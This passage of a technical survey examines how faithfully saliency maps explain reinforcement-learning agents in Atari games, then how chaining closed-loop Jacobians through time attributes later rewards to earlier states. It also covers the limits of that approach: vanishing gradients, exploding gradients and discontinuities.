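Atrey and colleagues conclude that the same saliency map is compatible with different behaviour and different rewards. To see how, suppose an agent at a junction has a logit of 0 for turning right. Its logit for turning left is 2 if the displayed score is even, −2 if it is odd and 0 if the score is masked. Masking changes the left logit by 2 in either case, so half the squared change, one measure of saliency, is 2 both times. A method that looks only at the chosen action's lead over the other also finds a drop of 2 both times. Both maps show that the displayed score affects the choice, but the agent turns left in one case and right in the other, and one of those turns may lead to an enemy.

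As the Amidar maps suggested, though, the policy did use the displayed score. Altering that score doesn't move the enemies or the passages, so the lost reward must have come from changes in the agent's actions.

In the third case study, enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies nearer and further away. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on object saliency, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. They report no correlation with the other methods either, but their figures for the blur maps show that all five enemies were more salient when closer in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers set the distance themselves, this relationship largely disappeared and only one enemy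 still had a significant correlation (−0.126), so distance was mostly not the cause.

Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not to explain behaviour. Huber and colleagues object that Atrey's method relies on people to form the hypotheses and inspect the maps, so when a hypothesis fails, the cause could be either the map or the person's interpretation of it.

### Randomised weights and uncovered pixels

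Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps without human readers. They trained deep Q-networks on Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game: occlusion, blur, SARFA, RISE and LIME. RISE hides random parts of the frame many times and averages the results. LIME divides the frame into patches, removes different combinations of them and fits a linear model to the outputs. The benchmark included no gradient methods.

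The first test was a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares each new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

Most of the methods passed the test of whether their maps depend on the network's weights, except the blur method, whose maps depended little on the weights of the output layer. This was because the method sums over all actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the dependence rose sharply, whereas replacing the blur with black made little difference. LIME passed on two of three similarity measures but did badly on the third, which compares edges, probably because its patches have the same borders however the weights change. A method can pass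 this test and still rank the pixels wrongly.

The second test checked how well the map ranked pixels by importance. It started with a fully hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the chosen action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues left out the reverse test, deletion, because it is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps.

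They hid pixels with either black or random noise. They also measured two outputs: the action's estimated value $Q$, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and its advantage, estimated as $Q$ minus the average over all actions. These are the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Method | $Q$, black | Advantage, black | $Q$, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
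| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Black occlusion was the best method for $Q$ when the test also hid pixels in black, but it did worse than a random map when the test used noise. Grey occlusion had the opposite pattern. The results also varied greatly from state to state, with standard deviations often larger than the averages. These conditions were favourable to the methods, because Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and tuned each method on the insertion test itself.

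No method did well on every version of the test. Occlusion was best for the value of the state and SARFA for the choice of action. For example, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at for Pac-Man highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. The score helps to predict how the game will go, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. Huber and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could identify the most relevant region in general, and advised researchers to define their question before choosing a method.

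The results of insertion and deletion tests are still sensitive to the size of the perturbed regions, what replaces them and which class's confidence is measured, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes in a case study on breast MRI.

Both of Huber and colleagues' tests measure how faithfully a saliency map reflects the network. $Q$ is the network's forecast of the return, and neither test involves playing on from a partly uncovered frame to measure the actual return.

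### Rebuilding the action from the scores

Chen and colleagues did test gradient methods. Their idea was that if attribution scores explain an action, one should be able to work out the action from the scores. They computed each feature's score for every possible action and assigned the feature to the action with its highest score, $G_i$. The features near the agent then voted:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_a \big|\{\, i : d_i \le \lambda,\; G_i = a \,\}\big|.$$

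Here $d_i$ is the distance of feature $i$ from the agent and $\lambda$ is a cut-off. If three pieces of food within range favour west and two favour north, the reconstructed action is west. The agreement score is the proportion of states in which the reconstructed action matches the network's choice.

Chen and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, SARFA and occlusion on versions of Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout, using at least 6,000 frames for each. Occlusion gave the highest agreement in most cases. They suggest that gradient methods did worse because they average over inputs that aren't valid game states and an all-zero baseline has no clear meaning in these games. Using probabilities instead of logits also improved agreement for every method they tested with both.

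The test also helps explain why distant food and ghosts received high scores in Pac-Man. When Chen and colleagues perturbed all the features at a given distance from the agent, perturbing distant ones rarely changed its action. A high score for a distant object therefore did not reliably show that the object affected the next move.

Agreement is a limited measure of a saliency map because it counts every feature equally, however large its score, while the map consists of the sizes of those scores. Chen and colleagues also reported agreement at the best cut-off for each game and defined distance using their own knowledge of the rules. Those choices, rather than the attributions, may explain part of the success.

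They also applied the test to four Pac-Man agents that won 0, 8, 49 and 90 per cent of their games. Votes based on ghosts matched the actions of the agent that never won about as well as they matched those of the better agents. Agreement based on ghosts that Pac-Man can eat for points increased with the win rate. This suggests that agents learn to survive before they learn to collect rewards, but the comparison covers only four agents, and the agreement score does not include reward.

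### Following saliency through training

Saulières describes a later comparison, from 2021, in which agents' saliency maps became more like human visual attention during training. This resemblance does not show that the maps are faithful to the network.

Beylier and colleagues (2025) respond to Atrey and colleagues' criticism. They add up the relevance within each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average it over 50 frames instead of interpreting single frames, which gives what they call an attention profile. They compute the profile on the same frames throughout training, so any change in it must come from the network's weights. They then test what the profile suggests by changing the game and measuring how the agent behaves.

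A comparison in Breakout covered four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. A2C and PPO train a policy directly, while DQN and QR-DQN learn action values and repeatedly reuse stored experience. In all four, relevance moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle before performance improved much. Later, relevance shifted back to the bricks, which held about 60 per cent of it in DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents.

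Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little relevance, affected none of them.

The four algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. A follow-up experiment came closer by varying only how much experience the agents stored. Relevance on the bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent as agents stored more, and DQN agents that stored less coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

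In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that earned no reward. This ball still had some relevance, and agents sometimes went for it when they could reach only one of the two. Across the versions of the game, agents most often chose the ball with the most relevance, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

This work answers much of the criticism. It tests its main claims with experiments, and the brick experiment measures reward. The maps remain uncertain, however. Doubling the size of the ball increased its share of relevance before the agent had learned anything. The broad patterns held when Beylier and colleagues repeated their work with other saliency methods, but SmoothGrad gave the bricks extra importance in A2C and PPO agents. Someone who relied on SmoothGrad alone might have wrongly expected these agents to fail when the bricks changed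 colour.

The profiles don't remove the underdetermination either. A 60 per cent share for the bricks doesn't indicate whether new colours will ruin the agent's play or just change it. Beylier and colleagues found out by changing the colours. They used the profile to choose this experiment, which is the exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues had recommended.

### From the network to the return

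Of these tests, only those that altered the score in Amidar and recoloured the bricks in Breakout measured reward under a changed input. Both kept the change in place throughout the game and recorded the overall loss of reward, so they can show that an agent relies on a feature, but not at which step the reliance mattered.

These tests would also miss the key in the corridor, because hiding it from the policy changes neither the actions nor the reward. A saliency score of 0 for "holds key" is faithful to the network, so it would pass any fidelity test. Showing that the reward depends on the key would require removing the key from the game itself. Toybox allows such changes, but Atrey and colleagues used them to test whether saliency followed the objects on the screen, not to trace a late reward to an earlier event.

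Gradients could in principle follow such effects if the game were differentiable. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in a form that supplies approximate gradients while reproducing the memory and screen of 64 games exactly. They could check these gradients against the console's fully known workings. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly 0, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon, because the cannon's position is a whole number and has no useful derivative. When they smoothed the position, the gradient correctly showed the cannon and the left and right directions. They have not yet used the system to test attribution methods on a learned agent.

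## Composing one-step gradients through time

Attribution scores for a single action measure only the state's effect on that action because their formulas contain only the policy. If the environment is also differentiable, the chain rule can continue from the action to the next state, then to the next action, and so on to a reward many steps later. This gives the sensitivity of the return to the state, which can be large even where the policy's gradient is zero.

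### The Jacobian of the closed loop

Suppose first that nothing is random. The next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ and the action is $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, where $\pi$ now returns the action itself rather than a probability. A small change in $s_t$ reaches $s_{t+1}$ by two routes. The world carries part of it forward directly: a car that starts a metre further along the road ends up further along. The policy also reacts to the changed state with a changed action, which moves the next state too. Adding the two routes gives

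$$M_t = \frac{d s_{t+1}}{d s_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call $M_t$ the closed-loop Jacobian and $\partial f/\partial s$ alone the open-loop Jacobian in *SurGE*, a method for designing legged robots. A gradient saliency map shows $\partial\pi/\partial s$, which is only one factor in $M_t$. How much it matters depends on how strongly actions affect the next state.

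The sensitivity of a later state is the product of the Jacobians in between,

$$\frac{d s_{t+k}}{d s_t} = M_{t+k-1} \cdots M_{t+1} M_t.$$

Each reward $r(s,a)$ depends on the state of its own step, both directly and through the action, so the sensitivity of the return is a sum over reward times:

$$\frac{d G_t}{d s_t} = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\right)_{t+k} M_{t+k-1} \cdots M_t.$$

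If the only reward comes at the end, a single term remains, and it contains every Jacobian along the way.

Nobody needs to compute these products one by one. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, write the same sum as a recursion,

$$V_s = r_s + r_a \pi_s + \gamma\, V'_{s'}\,(f_s + f_a \pi_s),$$

where subscripts stand for derivatives and a prime marks the next step. The calculation starts at the last step, after which no reward follows, and works backward. One pass gives the sensitivity of the return to the state at every step of the episode. It only ever multiplies a row of numbers by a matrix, which is much cheaper than multiplying the matrices together.

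### One number, three steps

The smallest useful example has a single number as its state:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,x(t).$$

Without control, $x$ grows by 10 per cent per step. The policy pushes $x$ back towards zero, and the closed-loop Jacobian is $1.1 - 0.5 = 0.6$.

| Steps later | Sensitivity of $x$, actions held fixed | Sensitivity of $x$, policy reacts | Gradient of the policy |
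|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.36 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.331 | 0.216 | −0.5 |

Starting from $x = 1$, the policy takes the actions −0.5, −0.3 and −0.18, and $x$ ends at 0.216. If $x$ starts at 1.1 instead, it ends 0.133 higher than before when we replay the same three actions, but only 0.022 higher when the policy chooses its actions from the new states.

Suppose the only reward is $-x^2$, received after the third step. The backward pass begins with the derivative of that reward, $-2 \times 0.216 = -0.432$, and multiplies it by 0.6 at each step, giving −0.259, −0.156 and then −0.093 for the starting state. With the actions held fixed, the gradient for the starting state would be −0.575, about six times as large.

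None of this is visible in the policy's gradient, which is −0.5 throughout. A steeper gradient doesn't mean a larger effect on later states either. The policy $u = -1.1x$ has a gradient more than twice as steep, but it brings $x$ to exactly 0 in one step, so the starting state doesn't affect any later state.

The calculation also has to include every path. At each step the change can travel through the world or through the action, which makes eight paths over three steps. The path that avoids all the actions contributes 1.331. The three paths through one action together contribute −1.815, the three through two actions 0.825, and the one through all three −0.125, for a total of 0.216. Ignoring the paths through more than one action would give −0.484, which has the wrong sign. The number of paths doubles with every step, but the product of Jacobians sums them all without listing them.

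### What the chain rule needs

*Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (Anand, Shen and colleagues, 2026) requires the dynamics, the policy and the reward to be differentiable. Any randomness must enter as separate noise whose distribution depends on neither the policy nor the system's design. For example, an action drawn from a normal distribution can be written as $a = \mu(s) + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random draw. Once the draws are fixed, the episode is a deterministic function of its starting state. The gradient then describes the effect a small change would have had with the same draws, and averaging it over many draws gives the gradient of the expected return.

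These conditions rule out discrete actions, unless a smooth approximation replaces them. They are also hard to meet for robots that touch things. According to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), gradients through a simulated collision vary wildly once the contact is as stiff as in reality. Zhuang and colleagues take derivatives from a simplified model of the robot and reset it to the state of an accurate simulator at every step. This stops the model from drifting away from the simulator, but it also limits gradient accumulation to single steps, so most of the composition through time is lost.

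Heess and colleagues learned a model of the environment from recorded transitions and used its derivatives along real trajectories. They warn that errors in these derivatives can compound as gradients are propagated backward through time, as prediction errors do when the model is run forward. A composed score from a learned model therefore describes the policy's behaviour in that model, which may differ from the environment the agent acts in. Even with exact derivatives, long products of Jacobians tend to explode or vanish, as Anand and colleagues note.

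The corridor with the key fails the conditions as it stands, because an agent either has the key or doesn't. But we can replace "holds key" with a number $h$ between 0 and 1 and have the door give a reward of $h$. The corridor leaves $h$ unchanged and the policy ignores it, so every closed-loop derivative of $h$ is $1 + 0 = 1$. After 20 steps the product is still 1, and so is the sensitivity of the return. The composed gradient therefore reflects the value of the key, although the policy's gradient with respect to $h$ is 0 at every step. This result depends on how we defined the reward between $h = 0$ and $h = 1$. If the door gave a reward of 1 for any $h$ above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, the gradient would be 0 at both $h = 0$ and $h = 1$.

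When a policy has memory, gradients also flow through that memory, so its contents must be treated as part of the state. Suppose the policy in the one-number example reacts a step late, with $u(t) = -0.5\,x(t-1)$. Its gradient with respect to the current state is 0, so a chain built from current states alone gives a sensitivity of 1.331 after three steps, the same as with no policy. Including $x(t-1)$ in the state gives the true sensitivity, 0.231.

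### Direct and total effects

The two sensitivities in the example have standard names in causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes the total effect of one variable on another as the second variable's response when someone sets the first and lets everything else change in response. The direct effect is the response when all other factors stay fixed. So 0.216 is the total effect of $x$ on its own value three steps later, and 1.331 is its direct effect with the actions held fixed.

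In a linear system, the direct effect is the same whatever values we hold the other factors at. In a nonlinear system, it can depend on those values. Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only together with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at zero, the amount the patient takes without treatment, but it does have one if we hold aspirin at a normal dose. Replaying an agent's recorded actions is like holding aspirin at zero, because it fixes the actions at what they were before we changed the state. It shows the effect of changing the state if the agent still took those actions, which it might never take in the changed state.

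For the return, the two effects can be equal. Anand and colleagues use the envelope theorem to show that a small change to an optimal policy doesn't change the objective it maximises, to first order. The same reasoning applies to states. If an agent takes one action in the example above and receives $-x(1)^2 - u^2$, the best policy is $u = -0.55x$. Starting from $x = 1$, the derivative of the reward is −1.21 whether the action reacts or stays fixed, because a small change to the optimal action doesn't change the reward to first order. The three-step task can give different values, −0.093 and −0.575, only because $u = -0.5x$ is not the best policy for that reward. Trained agents are seldom exactly optimal, so it isn't safe to assume that the two effects are equal for them.

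Derivatives split into a part through the world and a part through the policy because they describe very small changes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effects of larger changes need not split this way. It examines how a recorded episode would have ended if one agent had acted differently at one step, and separates the part of the effect that travels through later actions from the part that travels through changes of state.

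The separate effects of changing the state and changing the actions may not add up to their combined effect. In one example, an agent tries the door only if it picked up the key, and it didn't pick it up. If it had the key but kept its old actions, it would never try the door and would earn nothing. It would also earn nothing if it tried the door without the key. Changing both would earn a reward of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the effects add up by measuring the state's effect in reverse, as the reward lost when only the actions change instead of both. In this example, that assigns the whole effect to the state. Measuring the actions' effect in reverse instead would assign it all to the actions, so the split is partly a convention.

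The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI assistant. Overriding the assistant at one step would have raised the chance of success by about 82 percentage points. The decomposition attributes 45.6 per cent of this increase to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent to the change in the patient's condition.

### Chaining a causal model across steps

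*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) computes total effects on an agent's actions without differentiation. Wang, Meng and colleagues start from a trained policy, recorded episodes and a diagram of which variables influence which. They assume that the diagram is correct, that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and that these functions stay the same from step to step. They fit these unknown functions to the recorded episodes by regression or with small neural networks.

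To score feature $i$ of a state, they first work out what the noise must have been, by subtracting the fitted prediction from each recorded value. They then shift the feature by a small amount $\delta$, recompute everything downstream with the same noise, and record how much the action changes:

$$w_i = \frac{\big|\,a_t(s_i + \delta) - a_t\,\big|}{\delta}.$$

Wang and colleagues average the results for an upward and a downward shift. Their score is a finite version of the total derivative that also lets features of the same state affect each other, whereas the Jacobian changes one feature and holds the others fixed.

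They illustrate the difference with a policy that computes $A = c_1S_1 + c_2S_2^2 + c_3S_3$ plus noise. $S_2$ equals $c_{12}S_1$ plus noise $u_2$, and $S_3$ equals $c_pV_p$ plus noise. The policy does not observe $V_p$. The last two columns below use the constants from their test case and a very small $\delta$, and keep the signs.

| Feature | Direct effect (saliency) | Total effect | Direct, in numbers | Total, in numbers |
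|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | $c_1$ | $c_1 + c_2c_{12}\big(c_{12}(2s_1+\delta) + 2u_2\big)$ | 1 | −5.88 |
| $S_2$ | $c_2(2s_2+\delta)$ | $c_2(2s_2+\delta)$ | −3.44 | −3.44 |
| $S_3$ | $c_3$ | $c_3$ | 3 | 3 |
| $V_p$ | none | $c_pc_3$ | none | −3 |

$S_1$ ranks last by saliency score but first by total effect, with the opposite sign, because most of its influence passes through $S_2$.

Wang and colleagues present this as a contrast between causal and merely associational methods. That seems too harsh a judgment of saliency, which correctly measures the direct effect of an input intervention on the action but omits indirect effects through the environment.

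Their clearest experiment is a car that must cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. The state is the car's velocity, its distance $X$ from the start and its distance $D$ to the end. The best policy is to accelerate as hard as possible until a critical point and then brake as hard as possible (the printed formula seems to swap the two cases). The policy depends only on $D$, so $X$ has a saliency score of 0 throughout. In Wang and colleagues' diagram, $X$ determines $D$, and both variables' scores peak at 0.502 around when the car starts to brake.

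The score of 0.502 has little meaning by itself. The action jumps from one extreme to the other, so the score is the size of that jump divided by $\delta$, and a larger $\delta$ lowers the peak and spreads it over more steps. More importantly, the contrast with saliency depends entirely on the arrow from $X$ to $D$. Wang and colleagues argue that the distance travelled causes the measured distance to the end. But the two always add up to the length of the course, so the recorded positions alone can't show which way the arrow should point, and reversing it would give $X$ a score of 0, as saliency does.

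The diagram's contribution is less disputable in two other tasks. In a simulated irrigation task, rainfall gets a score even though the policy doesn't observe it, because rain raises humidity, which the policy does observe. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the scores differ from saliency only for position and angle. These are the features that also affect the policy through another feature, whether the legs touch the ground.

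### Scoring past steps in Blackjack

Wang and colleagues follow effects through time by joining copies of the diagram, one per step, and propagating a change at an early step through to the last. They tried this on Blackjack, where the state is the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11.

Shifting the player's total by 1 seldom changes the decision to draw or stick, so the action-based score for the total is 0 at most steps, although the total obviously matters. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second score based on the action value:

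$$w^Q_i = \frac{\big|\,Q(s', a') - Q(s_t, a_t)\,\big|}{\delta},$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the state and action after the shift. It picks up changes that bring the agent closer to a different decision without tipping it over. Like other scores for $Q$, however, it can be high for features that have nothing to do with the decision. Wang and colleagues construct a one-step task with reward $100\,S_2 + a\,S_1$, in which the best action depends only on the sign of $S_1$ but the $Q$-based score rates $S_2$ as more important. They recommend the action-based score by default and the $Q$-based one as a supplement.

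In a game with several draws, Wang and colleagues used the $Q$-based score to measure how much each earlier step mattered to the fourth action. The scores for the player's total and the dealer's card each stayed about the same across the earlier steps. This makes sense, since an extra point in the hand stays there until the end. Actions scored lower the further back they were, which Wang and colleagues take to be the general rule.

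The rule is based on one game and applies to Blackjack at most. It fails in the corridor, where the action taken 20 steps earlier determines the outcome. Even in Blackjack, the scores for past actions are hard to interpret because sticking ends the game. If the player had stuck instead of making an earlier draw, there would have been no fourth action to explain. The target is also the policy's $Q$-function estimate of a later decision's value, not the reward the player went on to receive.

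### Learning through memory and through the world

The same products of Jacobians appear when researchers train a policy by differentiating through a simulator. In training, the derivative is with respect to the policy's weights, and removing a path from the calculation makes the policy learn measurably less well. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (Li, Huang and Duan, 2026) uses this effect to test which paths through a policy's memory are useful.

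Their simplest case has a state that adds up past actions, $s_j = s_{j-1} + a_{j-1}$. The policy stores $n_j = w\,s_j$, and a later action reads the store, $a_t = u\,n_j$. The derivative of that action with respect to $w$, through the store, has two terms:

$$u\,s_j + u\,w\,\frac{d s_j}{d w}.$$

The first term, which Li and colleagues call representation credit, arises because $w$ determines what the policy records about a given state. The second, which they call closed-loop credit, arises because $w$ also shaped the earlier actions that led to that state. Standard methods for reducing computation over long memories block both kinds of credit.

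Li and colleagues blocked the two gradient routes separately. At each step, their program computes two identical copies of the memory input and stops selected derivatives in the copy that later steps use. The simulated flight is therefore the same in every version, and only the learning signal differs. Blocking either route also removes the paths that use both, so the effects of blocking each one overlap.

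In the main task, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to follow a moving target for 32 steps. The policy was a small transformer that could look back over the whole episode. Li and colleagues gave it exact velocity readings, noisy ones or none, since a policy that can't observe its velocity has to infer it from remembered positions. The table shows by what percentage the tracking error after 1,000 training updates exceeded that of a policy trained on the full gradient. Each figure is an average over 16 runs.

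| Removed from the gradient | Exact velocity | Slight noise | Strong noise | Velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation credit | −0.2 | −0.9 | 12.6 | 26.1 |
| Closed-loop credit | 0.2 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| Both | −0.2 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 33.9 |
| Everything that passes through an observation | 75.0 | 51.5 | 74.1 | 106.5 |

Credit through memory mattered only when the policy needed its memory to work out its velocity. But the last row shows a large loss in performance even with exact velocity. Stopping the gradient at every observation removes the term $\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$ from the closed-loop Jacobian, so the training signal treats later actions as fixed. In the one-number example, this means using 1.331 in place of 0.216. Li and colleagues were surprised by the size of the loss and suggest this explanation.

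They also multiplied the gradient by 0.8 each time it crossed from one physical state to the one before, leaving about a tenth after ten steps. With velocity hidden, this removed all the benefit of closed-loop credit, while representation credit stayed as useful as before. Because they had chosen the factor after looking at their results, they fixed the prediction before training 16 new runs. The performance loss from removing closed-loop credit fell from 18.5 to −0.4 per cent, and it fell by more than the loss from removing representation credit in 14 of the 16 runs. With noisy velocity, both losses fell, and the difference between them was too small to establish.

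The policy trained on the weakened gradient ended with 1.6 to 1.9 times the error. When Li and colleagues removed the links between physical states, leaving only the effect of each action on the next state, training stalled at 16 to 20 times the error. Learning this task therefore required gradients that reach across many steps.

The separation between the two routes may be specific to the quadrotor. In a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, removing closed-loop credit alone raised the median error by only 0.3 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for removing both routes, so representation credit could apparently compensate for its absence. Training on a cart-pole balancing task was too erratic for any comparison. The ranking of the two routes also changed with the length of training. After 2,000 updates with strong noise, the increase in error from removing closed-loop credit had fallen from 15 to 6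 per cent, while the average increase from removing representation credit had risen from 14 to 22 per cent, though with only eight runs this rise is uncertain. In all these tasks the policy received an error signal at every step, so none of them tests a reward that arrives only at the end.

Li and colleagues tried to judge the importance of each route from the size of its gradient, without training anything, but this didn't work. With velocity hidden, the closed-loop part of the gradient was 1.52 times as large as the whole gradient and the representation part 0.68 times, yet removing the representation part did more damage in those runs. With slight noise, the representation part was 1.74 times as large as the whole, but removing it did no damage. Parts can be larger than the whole because they partly cancel, as −1.815 and 1.331 did in the one-number example. The gradient also describes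 one moment of training, whereas the damage from a missing path builds up throughout training. Li and colleagues recommend comparing short training runs instead.

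## Why composed gradients fail over long horizons

The chain rule expresses the sensitivity of a late reward to an early state as a product with one Jacobian for each step in between. This works well over three steps, but over hundreds the product can vanish or explode, fail to reflect the event that decided the outcome, or be accurate only for changes too small to matter. If the Jacobians come from a learned model of the environment, they can also be wrong.

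Most of the evidence comes from research on training policies by differentiating through a simulator. This training uses the same product of Jacobians, so findings about the product's size and noise also apply to attribution. How well the policies learned is weaker evidence, because training can succeed with gradients that point in a useful direction on average, even if they are too inaccurate to explain a particular episode.

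### Vanishing and exploding sensitivities

In the one-number system with the policy $u = -0.5x$, each step multiplies a small disturbance by 0.6. A weaker policy, $u = -0.05x$, gives a factor of 1.05. The difference hardly matters over a few steps, but it soon becomes enormous:

| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ | $4 \times 10^{-45}$ |
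| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 17,300 |

When the state has several features, this factor is replaced by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) compared two untrained policies for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With ordinary random weights, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. When the same weights were divided by 100, the eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. Both policies controlled the same robot, so the difference came from the policy.

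Eigenvalues reliably show whether a disturbance will grow only if the Jacobian stays roughly the same from step to step. Suppose one step sets the first feature to twice the second and erases the second, and the next step does the same with the features swapped. Each step's Jacobian has only zero eigenvalues, but when the two steps alternate, a disturbance that starts in the second feature doubles at every step.

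A vanishing gradient may be correct. If the policy removes every small disturbance, a small change to the starting state has almost no effect on the state 50 steps later. But a larger change can have a large effect, which the gradient doesn't capture. Suppose the action in the one-number system can't exceed 1 in either direction. Starting from $x = 1$, the gradient after 50 steps is still $8 \times 10^{-12}$. At $x = 10$, however, the strongest possible action only just balances the system's 10 per cent growth, and from $x = 11$ the policy can't stop $x$ from growing to about 127 after 50 steps.

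Integrated gradients, computed through all 50 steps, would account for the 127 if the path ran from 0 to 11, because that path passes through the region where control fails. On a path from 0 to 1, they would be almost zero. The baseline and the input therefore have to lie on opposite sides of the relevant boundary, and the explainer may not know in advance where that boundary is.

An exploding gradient can also be correct but misleading. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) differentiated through 1,000 steps of a simulated humanoid under a trained policy and got a gradient larger than $10^6$. If a return is bounded between 0 and 1, a slope of a million can continue for at most a millionth of a unit, and beyond that the gradient no longer describes how the return changes.

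### Switches, contacts and thresholds

If an agent turns left when a sensor reads above 0.5 and right otherwise, the derivative of its action with respect to the reading is 0 everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined. Paths through the action therefore contribute nothing to the composed gradient, which is the same as if the recorded actions had been replayed. The gradient doesn't account for the possibility that a different reading would have made the agent turn the other way.

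Rewards can cause the same problem. *VisFly-Lab* (2026), a framework for training drones, gives a fixed reward for passing through a gate in a race, and this reward contributes no gradient. If a drone only just clears the gate's edge, a shift of a few centimetres could make it miss the reward, but the derivative of the reward with respect to the drone's position is 0.

Adding noise and averaging the gradients doesn't solve this, as Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, show with a simple step function. Their argument applies to a corridor door that pays 1 when the key variable $h$ is at least 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs $h$, the expected reward is a smooth curve,

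$$F(h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h - 0.5}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $h = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.84 and its slope is 0.48. But every sampled gradient is 0, so their average is 0 too. The samples also agree with each other perfectly, which makes the wrong answer look certain.

Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps so that a derivative exists everywhere. The average gradient is then correct in principle, but nearly all of it comes from rare samples that land on the ramp. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that is $1/\beta$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise 0. Its average is 1, but with $\beta = 0.001$, a batch of 100 samples contains only zeros about 90 per cent of the time, an effect they call empirical bias.

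Integrated gradients have the same weakness, but unlike plain gradients, they have a completeness check that can reveal it. On the path from "no key" to "key", every sampled gradient at the door is 0, so their sum is also 0, although the reward rises by 1. The check would show that the scores fail to account for this change.

Suh and colleagues tested how much these problems matter in training by comparing simulator gradients with estimates that add noise and use only the resulting returns. In one task, a block had to push another block to a target over 200 steps. Simulator gradients outperformed the return-based estimates when a soft spring represented the contact, but did worse when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a tennis-like task, a policy trained on simulator gradients missed many balls, while the return-based estimates produced a successful policy.

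Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the bias at collisions and in friction. They also expected it in the pushing task with stiff contacts, but there the trouble turned out to be noise. They then trained the standard simulated robots Ant and Hopper with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. The best method simply combined the two kinds of estimate at each step, giving more weight to the less noisy one:

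$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0] + \mathrm{Var}[\hat g_1]}.$$

Here $\hat g_1$ comes from the simulator's derivatives and $\hat g_0$ from returns alone. The method included no step for detecting jumps, so Onoda and colleagues conclude that noise is often the bigger practical obstacle.

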